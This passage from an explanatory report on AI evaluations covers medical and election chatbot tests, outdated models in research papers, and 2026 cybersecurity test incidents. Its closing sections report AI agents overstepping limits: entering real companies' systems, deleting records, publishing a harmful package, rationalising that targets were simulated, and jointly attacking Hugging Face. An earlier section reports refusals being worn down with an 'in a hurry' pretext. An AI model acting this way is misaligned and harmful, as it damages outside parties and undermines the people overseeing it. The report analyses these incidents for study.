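Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student's sudden and very severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions behind the choice. Bean and colleagues counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' lists.

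The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios and asked them the same questions directly.

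| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group, who used their usual sources, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded (odds of 1 to 2), about 47% of the control group did. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in choosing where to go for care. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time overall, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

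The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people on the first question. Any match counted as a success, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. The choice of care doesn't have this problem, because each answer was one of five options. The gap there was much smaller (56% for the models alone against about 43% for people), and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

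### What users left out and what models missed

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for mentions of conditions. The models named a relevant one in 69% of conversations on average, ranging from 66% to 73% by model. Out of 100 cases, a model given the full scenario names a relevant condition in 95. In conversation it does so in 69, and at most 34 or 35 people include one in their final answer. So about 26 successes are lost before the model makes a good suggestion, and at least 34 are lost afterwards.

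To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones. Thirty conversations can show what kinds of failure occur but are too few to establish how common each kind is.

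The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number, though all the participants were in the UK.

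Participants who passed over a correct suggestion seem only partly to blame, since they had usually been given little help in telling it from the wrong ones. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants did little better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random. Some also judged the advice by how it was delivered, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others coped well, including one who steered Llama 3 back to the right conclusion after it misread the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone.

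### Whether the model should have asked

Even an excellent doctor can't diagnose gallstones from a patient's report of stomach pain alone. On this view, the missing symptoms are a user error, and the 95% score is a fair measure of what the models know.

A doctor wouldn't stop at that sentence, though. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. People who knew that would need much less help. Asking for missing facts is therefore part of giving medical advice, and a model that doesn't do it is limited as an adviser, even if its medical knowledge is excellent. As in the dispute over letter puzzles and counting, the two sides disagree about which skills belong to the ability.

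It can be hard to tell whether the prompt or the model is at fault. In one pair of conversations, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Emergency care was the right advice, because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. The researchers present this as a case of inconsistent advice on very similar messages. However, only the participant sent to emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of such bleeding. The other participant left out this vital fact, but the symptoms they did report also fit meningitis, another emergency on the doctors' list, so GPT-4o had good reason to ask a question or advise urgent care even without it.

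Under METR's 2024 rules, the model's failure to ask for missing facts might count as spurious, because a developer could add a standing instruction to ask when a symptom began, where it is and how severe it is, and this might help with most medical questions. The trial didn't test such an instruction. If it works, the developer should add it, because patients who don't know which facts are missing can't be expected to write a prompt that asks for them.

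The trial's set-up could have made the models' questions less useful than they would be in real life. Participants knew only what was in the scenario, whereas someone with a real pain can press on it and report what happens. Real patients also have a stronger reason to be careful than participants paid £2.25, although fear may make them describe things less clearly. The trial can't show which of these effects is larger.

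Using another model to play the patient could save testers the expense of recruiting people. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations, with GPT-4o as every patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right care 57% of the time, both better than people did. But the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they read the scenario directly, which suggests that information is lost in conversation even when the patient is another model.

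The simulation was also bad at predicting which cases would give people trouble. Simulated patients' scores for identifying medical conditions were unrelated to people's scores. When choosing the type of care, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, while people's answers varied. The models' scores on medical licensing exam questions were no better as predictors. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while people using it for the same condition succeeded less than 20% of the time.

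All three models date from 2024, so the trial doesn't measure current chatbots. Bean and colleagues call their result a lower bound and expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether patients would benefit. Better medical knowledge alone can't help much with naming conditions, because the old models already did this correctly 95% of the time when given the full case. Nor did it help within the trial, where Llama 3 beat GPT-4o when tested without users, but people using Llama 3 did no better than people using GPT-4o. A newer model could still do much better by asking good questions and explaining which of its suggestions is most likely. A trial with similar participants would show whether it does.

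### The wrong-interface objection

Officials can look up the answers to voters' questions, so it is easier to tell whether a chatbot got them wrong. The companies have instead disputed whether the testers used the right product.

In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects gathered more than 40 election officials and other experts to grade five models' answers to 26 questions, such as how to register to vote in Nevada. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that 51% of the 130 answers were rated inaccurate by most of the graders on the team that reviewed them. GPT-4 did best by a clear margin, Claude was wrong nearly half the time, and Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral were wrong more than 60% of the time. None of the five correctly stated that Texas bars voters from wearing a MAGA hat at the polls.

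The testers had sent their questions through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other developers' software use a model. A consumer chatbot usually adds things to the same model, such as hidden instructions, web search, filters and links to official sites. These additions are in effect another scaffold, so the chatbot's answers can differ from the API's for the same reasons that agents' scores differ.

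A Meta spokesman called the analysis "meaningless", saying that Llama 2 was for developers and that when Meta put the same questions to its consumer chatbot, most replies directed people to official sources. Google also said its API might behave differently from its chatbot. Proof News acknowledged the limitation but answered that voters may use an API without knowing it, through other companies' apps. For example, Llama 2 powered chatbots on Poe and Perplexity Labs. Meta referred developers to a guide on responsible use, but the guide didn't mention elections.

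Meta was right that the test couldn't show how often its own chatbot misled voters, but "meaningless" was too strong. The results were a warning to developers who planned to offer Llama 2 to the public with nothing added. Anthropic's similar objection was weaker. It was introducing a pop-up that sent Claude's users to a voting information site and didn't appear through the API. But it announced the pop-up in mid-February, after the test, and a pop-up doesn't remove a wrong answer from the screen.

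Even if the testers had perfectly copied each consumer chatbot, 51% could not be read as an error rate for voters, because the questions were not a representative sample of what voters ask. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* states this limitation and explains that the questions came partly from election offices' pages on common misconceptions, partly from recent local controversies and partly from the experts themselves.

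### Seven chatbots before the 2026 midterms

A much larger test appeared just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it from Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group. It covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The test used, word for word, popular searches that Google suggests when people begin to type. These are closer to real use than questions written by experts, but people may write to a chatbot differently from how they search.

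*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the AI products' October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rate of wrong or outdated answers was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. If each of the seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

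The overall figure therefore describes few users. People who asked Claude faced more than twice the average risk, while users of the better products faced about half the average. A rate for the whole public would have to weight each product by how many voters use it.

NPR reported the results on 2 November, the day before the election, in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the story and the companies' replies. It reports that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers had done part of the work through an API. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable. Microsoft didn't blame the test and said it had "made improvements"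 to how Copilot handles election questions.

The testers' comparison directly addresses Anthropic's objection, which Proof News could not do in 2024. Its weight depends on how many answers the testers compared, and whether they compared error rates or only general content. For Anthropic's explanation to account for the gap between Claude's error rate of one in three and ChatGPT's one in ten, the missing safeguards would have had to catch about 70% of Claude's wrong answers. Microsoft's reply does not refute the October figure, and only a new test could show whether the improvements worked. That test would need new questions, for the same reason the retests of GPT-3 did.

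An earlier test is another reason to doubt that the interface explains Claude's result. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models with web search switched on, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in June 2026. They asked each model 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states, in both English and Spanish. The table shows the share of answers that were accurate and complete.

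| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Claude scored 25 points lower than GPT-5.5 in English, even though both were tested through an API. Anthropic's consumer product could close that gap only if it improved on its model much more than OpenAI's did. Many of the inadequate answers were incomplete, and 12% of the English answers across all the models were outdated or inaccurate.

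Meta offered no comparable API, so the researchers typed their questions into its consumer chatbot by hand. The chatbot got the lowest scores and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day, which shows that testing the product people use doesn't always produce better results. This doesn't refute what Meta said about its chatbot in 2024, which ran on a different model, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn against comparing Meta's results directly with the others. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* also tested consumer products. Free ChatGPT accounts and Google's AI search directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

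### Pushing a chatbot until it gives in

For a test, an NPR reporter posed as three New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but the reporter got around most of the refusals by saying that the voter was "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given the liberal and conservative voters a list of candidates, but none gave one to the independent.

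According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) offers evidence for the second claim. It describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude, in which people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, so requests for voting advice made up roughly one in fifty of those.

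That shows the requests are rare, but it doesn't show how often a chatbot gives in to them. The objection also misses the purpose of the test. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time". For a rule like that, a few failures under mild pressure matter even if most users never see them, and being in a hurry is an ordinary excuse.

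Routine questions sometimes expose bigger problems than hostile prompts do. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on false claims about elections, and no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time. In the 2024 test, the only question that every model answered to every grader's satisfaction was about claims that the 2020 election had been stolen. Developers had apparently prepared for these controversies, but models did worse on routine questions about deadlines and documents, where a voter has less reason to suspect a mistake.

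### Tests that can support a claim of reliability

To support a claim that the public can rely on a chatbot, evaluators need evidence from people like its users, from the product those people use, and from the realistic prompts on which it does worst. The health and election tests each provide part of this evidence.

| Test | Source of the prompts | What the testers used | Harder cases examined |
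|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | A sample of UK adults playing patients | APIs | Ten separate medical scenarios |
| AI Democracy Projects | Election officials and other experts | APIs | Local rules and controversies |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Popular Google searches | APIs for part of the work | Spanish, attacks on candidates |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Researchers, with advice from election officials | APIs, except for Meta | Spanish, false claims |
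| States United Democracy Center | Common voter questions | Consumer products | An account with election-sceptic browsing |

The Oxford trial has the strongest evidence about users, but it is also open to the objection that it tested the wrong interface, because participants chatted with the models through the researchers' own website. Repeating the trial with the consumer apps would answer this objection. Developers can study election questions more easily because they already have the conversations. Anthropic used its sample to count what people ask. Election officials could grade the answers in a similar random sample, with names and other personal details removed.

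A good average can hide poor results for one group of users. If a fifth of the people asking Muse Spark about voting wrote in Spanish, about 56% of its answers overall would be accurate and complete, only 5 points below its English rate. The people writing in Spanish would get such an answer only 38% of the time. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

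Testers who compare a model's scores across groups, such as states, have to choose the groups in advance and collect enough answers for each, because the lowest of several scores is often low by chance. Suppose a model answers 80% of voting questions correctly in each of ten states, and testers ask it 15 questions per state. There is an 83% chance that it will get 10 or fewer right in at least one state, and a tester might wrongly report that state as the model's weak spot.

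## Research papers that test outdated models

The Oxford health trial used models from 2024, but its results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Anyone who reads in 2026 that chatbots didn't help patients will probably think of the chatbot on their own phone, not Llama 3. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) calls this the "publication elicitation gap", the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reader takes it to describe.

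The gap can arise in three ways. Researchers may test an old model, or a cheap version of a model when its developer already sells a better one. They may also not report how they set the model up, so readers can't tell whether it could use tools or reason at length before answering.

### Measuring the gap

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models or the names of well-known ones, and found 112,303 records. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. This left 18,574 papers, mostly in fields such as medicine, education and coding.

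To rank the models, they used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper:

gap = score of the best model available when the researchers ran the test − score of the best model they tested

The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. About 17% of these papers tested the best model then available, while a quarter had a gap of more than 16.7 points.

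Only differences between scores are meaningful on this index, so the table compares some familiar pairs of models. The scores come from Epoch AI and the audit.

| Models | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5, released four months apart | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | About 8 |
| GPT-5 nano and GPT-5, released together | 11.2 |

The median paper was almost as far behind as one that tested GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, the day GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI estimates that the best available score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress.

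The gap also grew by about 4 points with each year of publication. In papers from the first months of 2026, the best model tested was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

### How firm the figure is

Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text of 4,766 papers, and only 18.4% of those they could check gave the date of the test. For the rest, they assumed that the researchers ran the test 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption.

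| Papers and assumption | Median gap |
|---|---|
| All, tested on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| All, tested 180 days before | 10.45 |
| All, tested 365 days before | 3.83 |
| The 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score | 3.52 |

(In the first three rows, a stated date replaces the assumption wherever a paper gives one.)

A gap of 3.52 points is only about three months of progress. The 746 papers require no guess about dates, but researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, so the figure may be too low for the other papers. Most tests may also happen closer to a year before publication, in which case the two estimates would nearly match. The first row is the most relevant to readers because it roughly shows how far behind the tested model was on the day the paper came out.

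The median gap depends nearly as much on another guess. In 1,897 papers, the main model was listed as "ChatGPT", with no version, and Gringras and Salahshoor treated it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. If it was always the best model that ChatGPT offered at the time, the median gap falls to 2.21. Neither assumption fits the evidence well. The full text named the model in 189 of these papers, and in 119 of those it was better than the assumed GPT-3.5 Turbo. But of the 75 tests run after GPT-4o came out, 46 used an older model. Leaving out every paper that mentions ChatGPT without a version gives a median gap of 7.49.

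The median stayed above zero under all these assumptions and when Gringras and Salahshoor replaced Epoch AI's index with two other rankings. So the typical paper tested a model that was behind the best, but 10.45 is a rough estimate of how far behind it was.

The audit's abstract gives a slightly different figure, 10.85. This seems to be left over from the first version, from May 2026, because the body of the revised version discusses a September preprint and gives 10.45 throughout. The abstract also gives 5.01 points for 728 papers with stated dates, while the body gives 3.52 for 746. The 4,766 papers with full text are sometimes quoted alongside the median gap, but they aren't the sample used to calculate it.

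### Why the models are old

Academic publishing is slow, and Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) reports that study findings can be partly outdated when they appear. Price may be another cause. According to the audit, a large reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a small or non-reasoning one from the same developer. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't estimate how much each cause contributes.

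In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analysed 11,628 publications about language models in healthcare. They measured the lag between the release of the newest model named in each study and the study's publication. The average lag rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Randomised trials, usually the most trusted kind of medical evidence, had a median lag of 21 months, and 62% of them had tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. The researchers think the choice of model matters more to the lag than slow research does. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no more than other studies.

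That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because it includes only 22 trials. A slow trial is also more likely to be in the discontinued group, since its model has had longer to go out of date. Slow research could therefore explain some of what Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute to the choice of model.

### Missing settings and general conclusions

Readers may know which model a paper tested but not what the model was allowed to do. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the papers' full texts for each model's settings.

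| Detail | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was switched on | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

If a paper reports that a model failed at arithmetic and doesn't mention tools, readers can't tell whether a code interpreter would have fixed the problem. The missing detail doesn't mean that the researchers chose badly.

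The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts worded their conclusions as claims about "AI" or "LLMs" in general rather than the models tested. DeepSeek classified the abstracts, and Gringras and Salahshoor corrected its results using abstracts they had coded themselves. The estimate was 50% or 59%, depending on which of the two coders they used as the standard. The odds that an abstract generalized in this way rose by about 23% a year.

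Some of these conclusions may be justified, because a paper that tested ten leading models counts the same as one that tested a single cheap model. The worst combination was much less common. In fields where a comparison with people would be expected, 8.9% of papers had a model at least 12 points behind, weak or unreported elicitation, and a general conclusion with no human comparison.

The audit found no clear sign that sceptics pick weaker models than enthusiasts do. Papers with negative conclusions had about the same gap as papers with positive ones. Negative conclusions go out of date more easily, though, because a later model may succeed where an old one failed.

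### The claim that reasoning had stalled

Gringras and Salahshoor give only an invented example, in which researchers test GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools and conclude that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". One real case is more informative because the researchers later reran their own test.

In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) used true-or-false logic puzzles from a benchmark called PrOntoQA. Each puzzle gives facts and rules, some of them irrelevant. They chose a version in which the rules contradict the real world. For instance, if every cat is a reptile, every reptile has feathers and Tom is a cat, then "Tom has feathers" is true. They tested three leading models in December 2023 and three more in August 2024, using six prompts, some of which taught the model a strategy. The table leaves out the two weaker models from 2023.

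| Model | Tested | No strategy | Work forwards from the facts | Work backwards from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | December 2023 | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2024 | 83% | 97% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | August 2024 | 73% | 98% | 93% |

The newer models did no better overall than GPT-4 when the prompt included a strategy. GPT-4o did better when it didn't, apparently because it wrote out its reasoning by default, while GPT-4 usually answered in a word or two. McGinness and Baumgartner attributed this to hidden prompts or to training in step-by-step reasoning, and concluded that progress in language models' reasoning abilities had stalled over the nine months.

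The results show only that three models from 2024 didn't beat GPT-4 on these puzzles when the prompt supplied a strategy. Even that is weak evidence of a stall, because GPT-4 had already reached 99% with its best prompt, which left almost no room for improvement. A user who typed in only the question did get a better answer from GPT-4o than from GPT-4, whatever the reason.

The timing was also unlucky, because OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, a month after the second round of tests, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were available by the time the paper appeared in May 2025. McGinness and Baumgartner then ran the puzzles on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In September 2025 they reported, in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect and that models trained to think before answering were a significant improvement.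 The general claim in the first paper's title no longer held four months after publication, but its measurements of the older models are still valid.

### What an old model's failure can show

It would be a mistake to assume that every old failure has gone away. In July 2025, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reported that the thinking models of the time consistently failed easy tasks such as counting and travel planning, and for much the same reasons as earlier models. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a limit shared by nine models in decisions about cancer treatment, and eight of the nine came out between December 2025 and April 2026. (Those models have successors by now too.)

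The size of the gap can't show which failures will last. Epoch AI's index measures general ability, and Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low and still be very capable in its own field. A newer model can also do worse on a particular task. In a preliminary test, McGinness and Baumgartner found that Claude 3 Opus did better on their puzzles than the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that their audit can't show whether any particular result would change with a better model.

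Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, makes the best case for learning something general from old models. Discussing the Oxford trial as an example, Reiter argues that a problem shared by several obsolete models may be a fundamental limitation of the technology. That is a good reason to test new models for the same problem, but not to assume they have it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had little trouble with the River Crossing puzzle that the models in Apple's test had failed.

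Old models can also be the right ones to test. If a hospital runs a two-year-old model because it is cheap or already approved, its patients need to know how that model performs. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis with the best affordable model instead of the best model, but didn't have the past prices to do it, so some of the gap they found between the tested models and the best ones may reflect sensible choices. Results from an old model still wouldn't support a conclusion about "AI", because another hospital may run something quite different.

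Researchers with results from an old model can either limit their conclusion to the model, settings and dates they tested, or rerun the test on the systems they want to write about. Adding "newer models may do better" to a general conclusion isn't enough, because readers still have to guess whether the finding applies.

*One Run Is Not Enough* (November 2026) mostly takes the first option. It reports that four OpenAI models from spring 2025 gave different answers to data science questions from run to run, and it states that it doesn't claim the same of newer models. But it also says that its main finding, that a single run is an unreliable basis for evaluation, doesn't depend on the model. That goes a little too far, since one run would be enough for a model that always gave the same answer.

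*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested six models on risk prediction in August 2026, then five newer ones that were available in September. Both groups received the same seven kinds of prompt, with 30 requests for each prompt on each dataset. The paper reports the groups separately, so readers can see whether the newer models do better.

A rerun can't always check the original result, because developers withdraw old models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found in August 2026 that 10 of the 15 models it named were no longer available. *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated earlier mental health evaluations with replacements for retired models, and several scores changed a lot. Such a rerun gives good evidence about the replacement, but a different score can't show whether the first measurement was wrong.

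Tests that involve people are also much harder to rerun. A program can put the same 300 puzzles to a new model in a day, while repeating the Oxford trial would mean recruiting another 1,298 participants. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials commit to the newest available model at registration and adapt from there, or treat the model as a replaceable part of the design. If a trial switched models halfway through, its researchers would have to report the results for each model separately, and each group would have fewer patients.

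## Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies had to explain tests in which their models had broken into real organisations' computers while working on practice exercises. In the earlier cases, people mostly disagreed about what a model could do. Here nobody doubted the models' ability, but people disagreed about whether the models had behaved badly or had only done what a faulty test led them to do.

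Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which Claude reached real systems during tests. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. In each exercise, Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on a practice machine. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the setting was a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the internet reachable. Neither company noticed, though both could have caught the problem by testing the network beforehand or monitoring the runs live.

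| Model | What else went wrong in the test | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and Anthropic's command for giving up didn't work | Entered an outside system and read one person's data | It ran out of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real one | Entered the real company's system, copied user data and deleted records | The system stopped responding |
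| Claude Mythos 5 | – | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Entered an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because its models had been misinformed and practice networks often contain realistic details. (Alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what people want from it.) In September Anthropic revised this judgement, saying that both the configuration error and the models' misaligned behaviour were failures. It also admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said about its own beliefs.

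### What the models could have noticed

Anthropic says the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, continuing a task even when that could do harm. Its clearest example is Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct. When real security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 interpreted them as scripted characters in the exercise.

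To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had received during the run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. At the time, the original had clearly said so about only 1%.

That comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies hadn't read the false statement in the prompt, and Anthropic asked them directly whether each result looked real. A model with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence before concluding that the internet is real. How much more depends on how realistic simulations usually are. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure it is in a simulation, and the model then sees five independent signs of the real internet. If each sign is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the model should be 71% sure that the internet is real.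 If each is only 1.1 times as likely, because good simulations copy such details, it should be less than 2% sure.

A model doesn't need to be sure its target is real before it stops. In one test, Anthropic paused the record of the run and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. A 5% chance of attacking a stranger seems a good enough reason to stop when stopping would only leave an exercise unfinished. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, Mythos 5 lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Across all the answers in which it admitted some chance of real harm, the same follow-up question led it to withdraw the admission 56% of the time and to stop or scale back only 7% of the time.

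Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, so a false belief about the internet can't excuse the model. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because it could reach the company's site from the exercise and the names matched. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, Opus 4.7 acknowledged every time that nobody had.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide their actions, work with other copies or pursue a goal other than the exercise. The models therefore seem to be at fault only for being careless about outsiders while doing their assigned task.

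### Changing the test, then the model

The record of one run can't show what the model would have done with different information, so Anthropic edited the records, restarted the models from points shortly before or during the harmful behaviour, and counted how often they went ahead with it.

| Model | Change to the record | Reruns in which it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
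| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system barring access | 23%, almost all only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the internet was real | About 45%, much the same as without them |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the server was on the public internet | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 0% |

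(After the plain statement, Mythos 5 still looked for a simulated place to publish its package in 22% of reruns.)

All three models stopped when the situation was made completely clear, which supports blaming the test. Anthropic thinks a prompt listing the permitted systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But hints given to Mythos 5 raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, and it went ahead just as often. This is evidence against blaming the test, because if Mythos 5 had been relying on its belief that it was in a simulation, doubting that belief should have made it more cautious.

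Clear instructions also became less effective within a few steps. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The original run had more than 1,800 steps, so a warning at the beginning might not have been enough.

The reruns also weakened one of Anthropic's reasons for optimism in July, which was that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. When Anthropic restarted that model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If it tends to stick with its earlier decisions, it might continue for much longer.

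Anthropic also compared models in one simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. Since the scenario was the same, differences this large are good evidence that the model matters too. The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the software running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Also, the models that concluded they were in a simulation were correct this time.

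Part of the difference may come from training. Anthropic left some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible out of Mythos 5's training because it suspected they made the model lazy, a decision it now considers a mistake. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and finished training it with a wider range of these exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, this version had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

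Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and the model still took unauthorised actions. This makes it harder to blame everything on the hidden connection.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 21 July, nine days before Anthropic's first report, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI ran inside its network. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, an internet connection had been left open by mistake.

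OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames both the models and the company. The models had learned to cheat during training and rarely gave up on a task. OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it uses in its products and hadn't responded properly to warning signs that one team saw in late May. The tasks also contributed, apparently because being stuck pushed the agents towards cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission.

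Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' runs. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The test's instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task, and agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, with one reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

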